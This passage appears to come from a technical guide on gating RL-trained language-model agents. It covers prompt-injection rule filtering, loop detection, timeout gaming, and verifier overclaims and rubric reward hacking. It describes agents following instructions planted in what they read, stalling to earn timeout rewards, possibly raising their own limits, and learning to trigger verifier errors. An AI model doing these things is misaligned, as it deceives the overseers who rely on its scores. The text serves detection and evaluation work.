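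In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) tested selecting episodes by both success and rule-following. The agent performed banking, travel and office tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads, such as an instruction to send money to a stranger. Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each group of tasks, and a program turned it into fixed rules. One rule blocks a payment unless the user named the recipient or the recipient appears in the account's history. Because the rules are deterministic, Yu could run them over stored episodes to see which calls they would have denied.

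The model attempted the training tasks many times, and Yu kept only the episodes in which it completed the task with no denied call. The model then trained on those episodes. This is simpler than the reinforcement learning described so far because the model doesn't generate new episodes as it learns, but the selection rule resembles a small acceptance gate.

A control version selected episodes on success alone. Of the 570 successful episodes it could draw on, 71 (12%) contained a call that the rules would deny. In 45 of these, the agent completed the user's task but also followed an instruction in planted text, and a success rate would have counted all 45 as successes.

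In the other 26 episodes, the rules wrongly blocked an action the user had requested. For instance, they blocked a bill payment because the account number appeared in the bill and not in the user's message. So more than a third of the flagged successes were false alarms. Yu recommends replaying the original model's successful episodes through the rules before training, to check that they block nothing the user asked for. A gate needs the same check. On a held-out travel task, the check exposed a rule that looked for any of twelve words signalling a request and so missed "add an event", which contains none of them.

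Filtering violations out of the training data made little difference. On held-out tasks, the original model made at least one forbidden call in 37.2% of episodes. Training on successes alone lowered this to 30.8%, and training only on successes without violations lowered it to 28.8%. The two training sets were similar because most successful episodes contained no violations. The rate fell much further, to 10.3%, when the model was also shown episodes that broke a rule, cut off just after the denied call, as examples of what to avoid. When the bad examples were failures that broke no rule, the rate was 31.9%. Yu counted violations with the same rules used to select the training data, so the 10.3% shows how well the agent learned those rules, including any mistakes in them.

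Part of the improvement came from the agent avoiding restricted tools even when it was allowed to use them. Before training, it attempted 91 denied and 24 allowed payments per 100 banking episodes. In the trained run for which Yu reports these counts, they fell to 0 and 2. The agent also stopped creating calendar events in the travel tasks, and its success on travel tasks that required such an action fell from 64.3% to zero, though that figure rests on only two tasks, each tried with seven different attacks. Success over all three groups of tasks still rose slightly, so a gate that checked only total success and forbidden calls would have accepted the agent. A team can catch this by also counting how often the agent uses restricted tools when it is allowed to.

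The result was more extreme in an airline booking test. After the same kind of training, with a hand-written set of rules, the agent changed no bookings in 60 conversations, so its violation rate (forbidden changes divided by all changes) was undefined. It still succeeded in 31.7% of conversations, presumably those in which it was right to change nothing, compared with 21.7% for the original model and 40.0% for the checkpoint it started from. A gate that compared the agent with that checkpoint would have rejected it, but a comparison with the original model would have shown success rising and violations falling to zero.

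The harness can enforce the rules during a test as well as count violations afterwards. With enforcement on, none of the planted attacks on the original model succeeded, but the agent still attempted a forbidden call in 39.2% of episodes. A gate should count those attempts, because otherwise it measures how well the harness blocks forbidden calls, and the harness is the same for both checkpoints.

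### A loop detector

A loop is harder to define than an invalid call because every step in it may be valid. The detector below compares recent steps to find a repeating block. It needs two settings: $k$, the number of repeats that count as a loop, and $P$, the longest cycle to look for.

1. Normalise the action by removing differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces, the order of named arguments and random temporary file names. Keep page numbers, line numbers and search terms.
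2. Normalise the observation in the same way, removing timestamps and process numbers.
3. Compute a fingerprint of the environment's state after the action, for example from the contents of the working files.
4. Store the action, observation and fingerprint together as one entry, $x_t$, and keep the most recent $kP$ entries.
5. For every cycle length $p$ from 1 to $P$, check whether the last $kp$ entries consist of the same block of $p$ entries repeated $k$ times.
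6. If they do, mark the episode as containing a loop and record where it began.

The test in step 5 is

$$x_{t-i} = x_{t-i-p} \quad \text{for } i = 0, 1, \ldots, (k-1)p - 1$$

With $p = 1$, the detector finds an agent that repeats one command. Longer cycles matter because an agent can also get stuck alternating between commands. For example, it might edit a line, run the tests, undo the edit and run the tests again, so that each round leaves the files as they started. With $k = 3$ and $P = 4$, the detector flags this loop after twelve calls, whereas one that compared each call only with the previous call would miss it.

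The next table runs the detector, with those settings, on some ordinary behaviour.

| What the agent does | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the same missing file three times | Loop | Yes |
| Edits, tests, undoes and tests again, three times over | Loop | Yes |
| Runs the same tests after three different edits | No loop, because the files changed | Yes |
| Reads pages 1, 2 and 3 of a log | No loop, because the page numbers differ | Yes |
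| Retries a download after two server errors and succeeds | No loop, because the third result differs | Yes |
| Checks a ten-minute build three times and sees "running" each time | Loop | No |
| Rewords one search three times and gets the same passages | No loop | No |

Checking repeatedly on a slow job, called polling, is sensible but looks exactly like a loop. If the build writes to a log file, the fingerprint can include the file's size, so that the state changes between checks and they no longer look like a loop. If the build writes no output, the detector can exempt repeated checks as long as the process is running and the agent waits between them. The exemption has to end when the process does, because otherwise an agent could keep polling a job that is no longer running.

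Retries need similar treatment. A third identical server error would trigger the detector, although trying again may be the right response to an overloaded server. The team can set a higher $k$ for errors that are usually temporary and keep the usual value for a missing file, which retrying is unlikely to fix.

The detector misses the reworded search, which is also the pattern in Verma's tool-call spamming. Comparing results works better here than comparing words, because a search that returns only passages the agent has already seen adds no information. This looser test will produce more false alarms, since an agent may have good reason to reread something. The team should test the detector on a hand-labelled sample of the incumbent's episodes and finalize its settings before running it on any of the candidate's.

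Some loops occur in the agent's text and never reach the harness as actions. In one experiment, Fan and colleagues replaced the part of their training system that assigned credit to individual steps. By the end of that run, the agent wrote one sentence about what it intended to do and repeated it until it hit the limit of 4,096 tokens. All 240 test episodes ended this way. A detector that compares actions would have found nothing, because there were hardly any actions to compare. An alarm on the policy's drift from its starting model might also have missed the loop, because measured drift stayed small throughout. A separate check for repeated text inside each output would have caught it.

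### The echo trap

Researchers also describe loops that no single episode reveals. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on simple games and a simulated shopping site. On several games, performance improved and then collapsed. Early in training on a gambling game, the model reasoned in varied ways about what each option might pay. Later it produced nearly the same reasoning every time. The team called this the *echo trap*. Training rewards a line of reasoning that happened to work, so the model produces more of it, and the next round of training reinforces it again.

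The repetition here occurs across episodes. The gambling game has only one turn, so a single episode can't contain an action loop. The warning signs appeared in the training statistics. In one run on Frozen Lake, a grid game with an element of chance, the spread of rewards dropped sharply at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. The model's entropy also tended to become erratic before a collapse. Training only on the starting positions whose results varied most delayed the collapse, and in one setting prevented it.

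A follow-up by many of the same researchers found that entropy can miss the problem. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe *template collapse*, in which a model's reasoning varies from one attempt to the next but no longer depends on the problem. They split the total variety of the reasoning $Z$ into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

Entropy monitoring tracks $H(Z \mid X)$, the variety in the reasoning $Z$ across attempts at the same problem $X$. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much information the reasoning carries about which problem it came from. $I(X;Z)$ can fall to zero while $H(Z \mid X)$ stays high.

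Estimating the second means calculating how likely the model would have been to write a given piece of reasoning in response to each problem in a batch. If the reasoning responds to its problem, the likelihood should usually be highest for that problem. If the reasoning is a template, the true problem ranks first only by chance, or once in 64 times for a batch of 64. A related score correlated modestly but positively with final performance (0.39), while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative.

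Chen and colleagues use "echo trap" for something closer to the loops the gate limits. They were training a 4-billion-parameter model to repair software. Between steps 75 and 125 of one run, its success on held-out tasks rose from 29.7% to 33.3%, while the average episode grew from about 36 turns to 76. A simple filter for degenerate episodes flagged 23 at the start of the run and 194 at step 125. The team rejected the step-125 version and kept one from another branch that scored 31.5%.

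The filter's main rule flags any episode that lasts more than 60 turns and fails. The rule is easy to compute, and it exposed a large change that did not show in the success rate. But it measures length rather than repetition. It would flag an episode that failed on turn 61 without looping, and it would miss a loop of twenty calls in a shorter episode or any loop in an episode that eventually succeeded. The 194 flagged episodes also include some in which the agent never edited anything, but most of the increase probably came from long episodes, since the share of episodes over 70 turns rose from 7.8% to 60.7%.

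The team's decision to reject the higher score is debatable. Nothing suggests that the extra successes were false, but they came with twice as many turns, and a difference of 1.8 points on 77 test tasks could easily be chance. A low loop rate alone doesn't show that an agent is good. In two later branches, the team cut the reward for longer episodes, and the agent ended up taking a single turn and solving almost nothing.

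### A robot that kept checking its work

The robot agent in *CaPtain* shows how repetition can ruin an agent that is still solving its tasks. In each episode, it had up to 60 turns to complete a task, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and was supposed to end the episode by calling `finish`. Fan and colleagues therefore measured success in two ways. *Host success* means the simulator found the objects in the right places at the end. *Strict success* also requires the agent to have called `finish`, because a robot that never signals that it is done is of little practical use.

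During training, they tested each saved checkpoint on 80 episodes. After about round 340, host success held steady near 65%, but strict success fell from about 60% to 44%, so by the end roughly a third of the episodes that reached the goal didn't count as strict successes. In those episodes, the agent put the bowl on the plate, then kept photographing it, measuring it and comparing the measurements until its turns ran out. It rarely declared success too soon. With only 80 episodes, a single checkpoint's results could easily be off by 5 points or more, but the trend continued over many checkpoints.

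The return, meaning the total reward for an episode, explains much of this:

| How the episode ended | Return |
|---|---|
| Task solved, agent called `finish` | 1 |
| Task solved, agent did not call `finish` | 0.25 |
| Task not solved, budget used up | −0.1 |
| Task not solved, agent called `finish` | −0.3 |
| Any other failure | 0 |

After the task was solved, each further turn carried a penalty of 0.005 and each further movement a penalty of 0.008, up to a total of 0.45. If the agent still hadn't finished after 15 turns in a solved state, the training software stopped the episode and treated it as solved without `finish`.

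Finishing clearly pays best, so the return didn't directly reward endless checking. It only discouraged it weakly. As in GRPO, training favoured the better attempts within a group, here four from the same starting position. Suppose three attempts at a hard task use up their budget and receive −0.1 each. The fourth solves the task and then takes measurements for 15 turns until the software stops it. Leaving out the smaller costs, its return is

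$$0.25 - 15 \times 0.005 = 0.175$$

The four attempts average about −0.03, so the fourth is well above average. This part of the update gives every step of the attempt the same credit, so it reinforces the needless measurements along with the good grasp.

The penalty for each extra check is also small compared with the loss it can prevent. A correct `finish` earns 1.3 more reward than a mistaken one, and a check subtracts 0.005, so an extra check breaks even if it turns a mistaken `finish` into a correct one once in 260 times.

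The training system also had a *critic* that might have corrected this. This small network received the true positions of the objects, predicted the chance of success after every step, and gave credit to steps that raised the prediction. But it had learned to predict host success, so once the bowl was on the plate, its prediction was close to 1 and calling `finish` couldn't raise it any further. The critic therefore rewarded the agent for grasping and placing but not for stopping.

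Fan and colleagues offer this explanation, and an earlier observation supports it. Without the penalty for continuing after success, the share of episodes that solved the task but never finished had risen to about 20%. They suggest training the decision to finish on a separate target that requires both success and a call to `finish`.

The released model is the checkpoint from round 300, before strict success declined. It reached 73.8% host success and 67.5% strict success on the 240 held-out test episodes. The 80 episodes used to select it appear to include 40 of those 240, which may have raised the published figures a little. The choice of checkpoint also mattered outside the original tasks. On RoboTwin, a benchmark with different robots, the checkpoint from round 400 called `finish` in at most 15 of 250 episodes.

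The loop detector described above would probably have missed most of this. Each check used a new image and returned slightly different numbers, so few entries would have matched exactly. A long run of steps that change nothing isn't suspicious in itself either, because this agent only looked at or measured the scene in 59% of its turns during training. Chen and colleagues' filter would also have missed it, since it flags long episodes only when they fail.

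A more direct measure is the number of steps the agent takes after the environment first reaches the goal. A simulator can record this easily, and a coding harness can approximate it by running the hidden tests after every edit without showing the agent the results. A few steps of checking are reasonable. If the average rises from 3 for the incumbent to 20 for the candidate, the agent has lost the ability to recognize when a task is complete, even if it solves as many tasks as before.

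## Exploiting time and step limits

The robot agent lost reward by re-checking its work until it ran out of turns. Under other scoring rules, running out of time earns more reward than finishing, or makes the results look better than they are.

Every episode needs a limit on turns, text or clock time, because a stuck agent would otherwise occupy a machine forever. Developers must then decide what reward a cut-off episode gets and how to count it. Those decisions make timeout gaming possible. It can develop without any intent on the agent's part, because training also reinforces episodes that reach the limit by accident if they score well.

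### Five ways a limit can pay

- *Stalling.* A timeout costs less than a wrong answer, so the agent does better by never answering.
- *Partial credit kept at the cutoff.* The agent collects rewards for intermediate steps and never delivers. In an example from Verma, it fills in a form and reaches the review page but doesn't submit. Verma's remedy is to pay for the steps only if the task succeeds, which leaves nothing to learn from when success is still rare.
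- *A check that passes by default.* The test program crashes or runs out of time, and the scoring script treats the absence of reported failures as a pass.
- *Dropped failures.* The evaluation leaves timed-out episodes out of the success rate.
- *A changed limit.* The candidate gets more time than the incumbent did, because the developers raised the limit or because an agent with access to the harness's settings raised it.

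An agent that is merely slow also produces timeouts, so each route needs its own test.

| Route | Test | If the agent is only slow | If the limit is paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalling | Allow more time | It solves more tasks | It uses the time and solves few more |
| Partial credit | Allow more time and look for a finished result | It completes the task | It collects step rewards but still delivers nothing |
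| Default pass | Repeat the check alone, with more time | The solution passes | The check fails or never finishes |
| Dropped failures | Put every started episode back in the total | The gain remains | The gain disappears |
| Changed limit | Give the incumbent the same limit | The candidate still leads | The lead disappears |

A weakness of the first test is that an honest agent facing an impossible task will also use up any extra time. Comparing the two checkpoints task by task helps. If the incumbent gave wrong answers to thirty tasks and the candidate gives no answer to the same thirty, the candidate is probably stalling.

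### When stalling beats trying

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a timeout 0. An agent whose chance of being right is $p$ can expect

$$p - 0.5(1-p) = 1.5p - 0.5$$

from answering. This is negative whenever $p$ is below one third, so on those tasks stalling is the better choice. In general, if a correct answer earns $c$, a wrong one $-w$ and a timeout $t$, stalling pays when

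$$p < \frac{t + w}{c + w}$$

Setting $t$ to −0.5 in the example brings the threshold down to zero.

A model trained with GRPO would quickly learn to stall if a wrong answer scored −0.5 and a timeout scored 0. If three attempts at a hard task end in wrong answers and a fourth times out, the group's average reward is −0.375. The timeout scores 0.375 above that average, so the update reinforces stalling.

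A penalty for wrong answers may be deliberate, since in some jobs a wrong answer is worse than none. The agent then needs an explicit way to decline that takes one turn and appears in the log as a decline.

Stalling can appear even without a penalty for wrong answers. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models to write programs and prove them correct. Early in training, most submissions scored near zero, so submitting was hardly better than not submitting, and the share of episodes with no submission rose over the first twenty steps. The team added a penalty of 1.5 for never submitting.

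A reward can also increase directly with the time an agent uses. *Timely Machine* (2026) gives solved episodes a bonus proportional to $\sin(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{T_{\max}})$, where $t$ is the time used and $T_{\max}$ is the limit. The bonus is meant to encourage agents to use the available time, but an agent that solves the task in a tenth of the time gets only 16% of the maximum bonus and could get nearly all the rest by waiting. The reward is zero if the agent misses the deadline.

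### Leaving timeouts out of the score

An agent solves 40 of 100 tasks and answers the other 60 wrongly. After more training it solves the same 40, but 30 of its 60 failures are now timeouts. If the evaluation excludes timeouts, the score becomes

$$\frac{40}{100 - 30} = 57\%$$

although the agent has not solved a single additional task. If all 60 failures became timeouts, the score would be 100%. The *ThunderSync* rule of counting exhausted budgets as failures prevents this, as long as nobody relabels timeouts as infrastructure faults.

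### Is the deadline part of the task?

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two situations that training software often treats the same way. In the first, the time limit is part of the task, so the agent must do as well as it can before time runs out and needs to know how much time is left.

Their simplest example has two states. Staying in state A gives a reward of 0, jumping to state B gives 1, and every later step in B gives -1. The best policy is to jump on the last step. An agent that can't observe the time can't learn this because state A looks the same at every step, so it does best by never jumping.

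Telling an agent how much time remains can teach it behaviour that works only because the episode is about to end. A simulated hopping robot, rewarded for distance, learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit, in what Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish", though it would have fallen over a moment later. In a small grid world with a penalty of 1 for every step, an agent that knew the remaining time stayed put whenever it was too far from a goal to reach it. Both policies are optimal under the stated rules, so they count as gaming only if the designers wanted a robot that keeps moving or an agent that always tries to reach a goal.

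In the second situation, the task has no natural end and the limit is only a training convenience. Pardo and colleagues then recommend *bootstrapping*, in which the algorithm fills in the missing future with an estimate. Many algorithms maintain an estimate $\hat v(s)$ of the reward still to come from each state $s$. After a step that earns $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the target for that estimate is

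$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task really ended} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a timeout} \end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. A robot trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million. The method is still in use for legged robots. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) explains that treating timeouts as falls biases the estimates, because it drops future reward that the robot would have gone on to earn.

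Bootstrapping doesn't suit most language-model agents. A coding agent that never submits has delivered nothing, but bootstrapping would still credit it with the reward that the value estimate predicts. GRPO also has no value estimate to bootstrap from. Developers who use GRPO mostly choose between giving a timed-out episode zero reward, penalizing it, and leaving it out of the update.

### Zero reward and penalties

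Giving zero reward to episodes that hit a limit teaches the agent to finish, but it also discourages good work that the agent didn't submit. In *SWE-Master* (2026), about 20% of a coding agent's episodes hit the limit on turns or text early in training, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests. These episodes all earned zero, although grading the unsubmitted code showed that about 24% of them had already fixed the bug. The average reward declined, and training eventually collapsed.

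The team grades whatever code exists at the cutoff and halves the reward, so the agent never earns more by stalling than by submitting the same code. But as with the robot agent's needless measurements, an attempt that stalls but succeeds can still reinforce pointless testing if the other attempts in its group fail. The team also tells the agent after each turn how many turns remain, in line with Pardo and colleagues' advice for tasks with real deadlines.

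Penalising cut-off answers pushes a model harder towards finishing. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and academic partners, warns that punishing every cut-off answer adds noise, because sound reasoning can be long. One alternative it offers is a penalty that grows with length. With a maximum of 20,480 tokens, an answer loses nothing up to 16,384 tokens, then progressively more, up to a full point at the maximum. At 18,432 tokens the penalty is 0.5, so a correct answer still scores higher than a wrong one of the same length.

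A length penalty can make giving up early score better than trying and failing. If the penalty is 0.5 times the fraction of available turns used, an agent that gives up after 2 of 100 turns loses 0.01, while one that tries for all 100 and fails loses 0.5. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) guards against one version of this in training a coding agent. A malformed call or a single response cut off midway earns −1, while an episode that runs out of turns or time receives its test score, normally 0. The main run had no length penalty, so the safeguard was hardly needed there.

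Discounting also acts as a length penalty, even on successful episodes. With $\gamma = 0.95$, each extra turn takes 5% off the value of every later reward. *ProCredit* (2026) found that discounting shortened episodes at every difficulty level. Success barely changed on easy tasks but fell on medium and hard ones, which needed the turns. *Long-MDR* (2026), on research agents, avoids this by applying its penalties for idling and reaching the cap only to unsuccessful episodes.

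### Leaving the episode out of the update

*Overlong filtering*, the other approach in *DAPO*, masks cut-off answers so that the update neither encourages nor discourages what the model wrote in them. On a maths competition test, adding the filter to plain GRPO raised accuracy from 30% to 36%.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) extends this to agents under the name *compact filtering*. It masks any episode that reaches the maximum context length, the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute timeout, even if the code passes the tests. An agent may fix the bug in its first ten steps without realising it and then edit files at random. Rewarding that episode would reinforce those edits. In one comparison, training without the filter collapsed earlier.

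*SWE-Master* rewards some of the same episodes that Together AI discards. The two teams disagree about whether an unsubmitted fix reflects mostly skill, which training should reinforce, or mostly luck. Both report that their choice stabilised training, but they used different models and settings, so neither result refutes the other.

The main objection to masking, which the blogger kalomaze raises in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, is that it trains the policy on a selected part of its own behaviour, while users get all of it. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) tested masking with PPO, a relative of GRPO that uses a critic to predict rewards. When they masked cut-off answers for both the policy and the critic, reward among finished answers improved, but the share of cut-off answers approached 100%.

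If timeouts earn zero, the average reward is

$$E[R] = P(\text{finish}) \times E[R \mid \text{finish}]$$

and masking both networks optimises only the last factor. To use invented numbers, a policy that finishes 80% of its answers and averages 0.5 on those earns 0.40 overall. If it later finishes 20% and averages 0.9, it earns 0.18, but a chart of finished answers shows a large improvement. This is the 57% score again, now inside the training loop.

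The fix is to mask cut-off answers when training the policy but not when training the critic. In the example, a critic trained only on finished answers predicts 0.9, so a typical finished answer just matches the prediction and gets no reinforcement. A critic trained on every answer predicts 0.18, so a typical finished answer scores 0.72 above the prediction. Zhou and colleagues found this version the most stable of the three they compared, though not fully stable. GRPO uses the group average instead of a critic, so the effect of masking depends on whether masked episodes still count towards that average.

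Other results suggest that masking helps most when the limit is tight. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), on maths and code, masking helped at a limit of about 8,000 tokens, made almost no difference at 24,000, and was worse than training without it at 32,000. A tight limit cuts off many sound answers, so punishing cut-off answers adds noise to training. *VL Norm* (2025) found that on a number puzzle, overlong filtering produced the longest answers and the sliding penalty the shortest, and neither helped.

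*ScienceIDE* (2026), which trains agents on scientific software, offers evidence in favour of masking. A run without the mask peaked at an average reward of 0.573 and then fell to 0.078, while a masked run rose from 0.487 to 0.914. The comparison is loose because the two runs started from different reward levels. Cutoffs became rarer in the project's reported runs, which presumably used the mask, falling from 39.5% to 6.6% on one codebase, so masking doesn't always encourage timeouts.

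Practice remains divided, as the published settings of four coding projects show. The NVIDIA row comes from *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, the company's guide to reproducing its training.

| Project | Limits in training | Episode that reaches a limit |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSWE* | 20 minutes, plus step and context limits | Masked |
| *SWE-Master* | 150 turns, 90 minutes | Graded as it stands, at half reward |
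| NVIDIA | 200 turns, 60 minutes | Overlong filtering switched on |
| *Arctic-SWE*, main run | 100 turns, 131,072 tokens | Graded as it stands, normally 0 |

### When the verifier runs out of time

Verifiers have time limits too. Ma and colleagues allow 30 seconds to check a proof in Dafny and 90 seconds in Nagini, a similar system for Python, and they count a timeout as a failure to verify. A policy therefore can't gain by writing proofs that make the checker time out. But a valid proof that needs 40 seconds in Dafny also fails, and one close to the limit may pass on one run and fail on the next.

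Their reward shows how a check can pass by default. It gives partial credit for the share of required facts proved, calculated by subtracting the failures that the verifier reports. The verifier reports no failures for a program that doesn't compile, so the program would receive full partial credit if the team didn't set its score to 0. *Arctic-SWE* takes the same precaution with ordinary tests. It requires every expected test to appear in the results and pass, so a crashed test run counts as a failure.

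Agents in Ma and colleagues' system may submit repeatedly, and the best submission counts. Each resubmission of an unchanged program carries a 0.25 penalty, up to a cap. The system also returns the stored result from the earlier check, so an agent can't keep resubmitting a borderline proof until the verifier happens to finish in time. The team gives no credit for individual turns, because doing so had slightly rewarded useless extra turns and taught the policy to pad its episodes.

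*Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026), a paper on proving that security protocols are safe, treats slow proof steps more leniently. If a step times out, the software retries it with a longer limit. A step that then succeeds receives a fixed penalty, and the software permanently rules out one that fails again. This separates slow steps from hopeless ones but uses more computing time.

A team can also change the verifier's time limit. To save time, *DeepSWE* gave the tests 5 minutes in training instead of the official benchmark's 30. A fix whose tests take 10 minutes earns nothing in training but can pass the official evaluation. The different limits are harmless if the gate applies the same one to both checkpoints, but comparing one checkpoint's training score with another's official score is misleading.

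### What the gate should record

The gate needs three measurements.

The *timeout rate* is the number of episodes that hit a limit divided by the number that started. The log should record which limit ended each episode, because running out of turns and running out of clock time have different causes. *SWE-Ladder* (2026) groups truncated text, exhausted steps and timeouts into one class for its reward, but that grouping would be too coarse here. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) also counts episodes that its harness stops early because success has become impossible within the limit. Leaving those out would understate how often limits matter.

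A high timeout rate isn't proof of a bad agent. Ma and colleagues tested a model trained on Dafny with Verus, a verifier for a programming language absent from its training. Its success rate was 36.6%, up from 17.2% before training, yet 91% of its episodes hit the turn limit. More than a quarter must therefore have both succeeded and hit the limit. For a guardrail, the share of all episodes that hit a limit *without* solving the task is safer than the raw timeout rate. (This model might still fail the gate, since 70.4% of its turns contained no valid action, up from 51.0%.)

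The second measurement compares the *reward earned on timed-out episodes* with the reward for finishing with a wrong answer. If timeouts earn more on average, training can favor them. Under the *SWE-Master* rule, with 24% of cut-off episodes already solved and half reward for each of those, a timeout earns about 0.12 on average and a finished failure earns 0. This gap doesn't prove gaming, because the reward comes from real fixes, but it is a reason to check the timed-out episodes for it.

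The third is *success at several limits*, with unfinished episodes counted as failures. These figures are invented:

| Turn limit | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24% | 15% |
| 50 | 35% | 33% |
| 100 | 40% | 46% |
| 200 | 41% | 52% |

This candidate is slow but capable, since its success keeps rising when it gets more turns. A stalling agent's success would level off while its timeouts stayed high. The table also shows that unequal turn limits inflate the candidate's gain. At 100 turns, it beats the incumbent at 50 turns by 11 points, but it leads by only 6 when both get 100. Whether to accept the candidate depends on the turn limit it will have in use.

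*SWE-Master* reports success at limits from 25 to 150 turns. Success rose with the limit and began to level off beyond about 125 turns. One long run can supply the figures for every shorter limit only if the agent doesn't know how many turns remain. An agent that sees the countdown may work differently under a shorter limit, so it needs a separate run for each limit.

### Clock time and model speed

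A single wall-clock limit lets a faster model generate more tokens. In ten minutes, a model that writes 60 tokens a second can produce 36,000 tokens, and one that writes 120 can produce 72,000. If both need 50,000 tokens to reach the same correct solution, only the faster one finishes.

Two checkpoints of the same model normally run at the same speed, but their servers may not be equally busy. During one *Arctic-SWE* run, one copy of the model was handling 186 requests at once while the others had 8. If the candidate's episodes had gone to the busy copy and the incumbent's to the others, a clock limit would have penalized the candidate for server load. Mixing both checkpoints' episodes across the same machines reduces this risk.

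*When the harness decides success* (2026) describes a slow run whose score fell from 58.17 to 18.11 when it was repeated. In the first attempt, an agent playing a six-level puzzle game solved five levels before reaching a 12-hour limit after 236 actions. The study repeated the run under a rule about response delays and counted the second result, in which the agent solved three levels before reaching the same limit after 214 actions. The rule lowered the score here, but a team that chose which runs to repeat after seeing the scores could just as easily raise it.

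Limits on turns or text don't depend on server speed, but they have other biases. A turn limit favours agents that make many calls in one turn. *ToolBottleneckBench* caps each response at 1,024 tokens. For some models this cap also covers reasoning, and those that reason at length reach it, even though half of the responses in successful episodes used 152 tokens or fewer.

A limit on turns or total text is usually fairer for comparing ability than a strict clock limit, with a generous clock limit added to stop episodes that hang. If users will wait no longer than ten minutes for an answer, the gate also needs a test that limits each episode to ten minutes on the hardware that will serve them.

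## When verifiers disagree

A training verifier can reward failed work, as Tan's proof checker did with programs that merely returned a constant. To detect such cases, the gate runs the reference verifier on the same held-out episodes and compares the verdicts. The share of episodes on which the two differ includes both false passes, which raise the measured score, and false failures, which lower it.

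### Overclaims and underclaims

An *overclaim* is an episode that the training verifier passes and the reference verifier rejects. An *underclaim* is the reverse. Let $O$ and $U$ be their shares of all episodes, $M$ the success rate according to the training verifier, and $R$ the success rate according to the reference. Both success rates include the episodes that both verifiers pass. $M$ also includes the overclaims and $R$ also includes the underclaims, so

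$$M = R + O - U$$

Total disagreement is $O + U$. These invented figures show why the total isn't enough:

| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Reference success, $R$ | 50% | 50% |
| Overclaims, $O$ | 4% | 8% |
| Underclaims, $U$ | 4% | 0% |
| Total disagreement | 8% | 8% |
| Measured success, $M$ | 50% | 58% |

Measured success rises by 8 points although the reference verifier finds no improvement, and a guardrail on total disagreement would not trigger.

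Ordinary training could produce this combination. Many underclaims are correct answers in a form that the checker doesn't recognise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an audit of four configurations of common maths checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms. A policy that learns which form its checker expects will have fewer underclaims. If it also learns a shortcut, its overclaims will rise, which can leave the total unchanged.

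The gate therefore needs a limit on the overclaim rate $O$ as well as on total disagreement. The total still matters because a rise in the underclaim rate $U$ can hide real progress. If $U$ rose from 4% to 10% while $O$ stayed the same, a real gain of 6 points would not show up in the measured score.

If a team has the resources to run the reference verifier on every held-out episode, it should use $R$ as its held-out success. The overclaim rate is still useful, because a policy that has learned to fool one verifier may partly fool the other. Otherwise, the team can run the reference verifier on a random sample of the episodes, estimate $O - U$ from that sample and subtract the estimate from $M$.

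*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, proposes a check that takes less work, in which a panel of other verifiers judges only the episodes that the training verifier passed. The result is the share that the panel rejects, $O/M$, which is 8% for the incumbent above and 14% for the candidate. The check doesn't measure underclaims, so it can't recover $R$.

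The overclaim rate also depends on how many episodes fail. Suppose the training verifier passes 10% of failed episodes, which is its false-positive rate. If 60% of episodes fail, $O$ is 6%, and if 40% fail, it is 4%. So a candidate that solves more tasks should have a lower overclaim rate. If $O$ stays at 6% while failures drop from 60% to 40%, the false-positive rate has risen to 15%. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which tests verifiers before training starts, therefore reports the false-positive rate separately from the overclaim rate and total disagreement.

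### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Some overclaims are just noise. Suppose the training verifier passes a fixed share $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a fixed share $b$ of right ones, at random. If the reference is accurate, then

$$M = a + (1 - a - b)R$$

With $a$ and $b$ both at 10%, a real gain of 10 points is measured as 8. As long as $a + b$ is below 1, fixed random errors can shrink a gain but can't create one. A measured gain that clearly exceeds the reference gain therefore suggests that the verifier's error rates have changed along with the policy's outputs.

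The effect on training also depends on the kind of error. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger cause learning to stall or collapse. In one experiment they describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. In another, the verifier passed wrong answers that contained the word "python". The trained model solved 0.6% of its problems at the first attempt, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a clean verifier.

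A trigger does more damage if the policy already produces it fairly often and it raises the reward a lot. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. A low overclaim rate before training is therefore weak reassurance, since a rare error can become common once the policy learns to trigger it.

### Scores that separate during training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked this process in models that answered medical and science questions. A *rubric* is a question's list of weighted criteria, such as "mentions the usual age range". A language model judged whether each answer met each criterion, and the weighted total was the reward. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three even more capable models from different companies graded the same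 answers, but its grades were never used as the reward.

Every 25 training steps, the team identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same 25-point rise on medical questions as the original 7-billion-parameter model.

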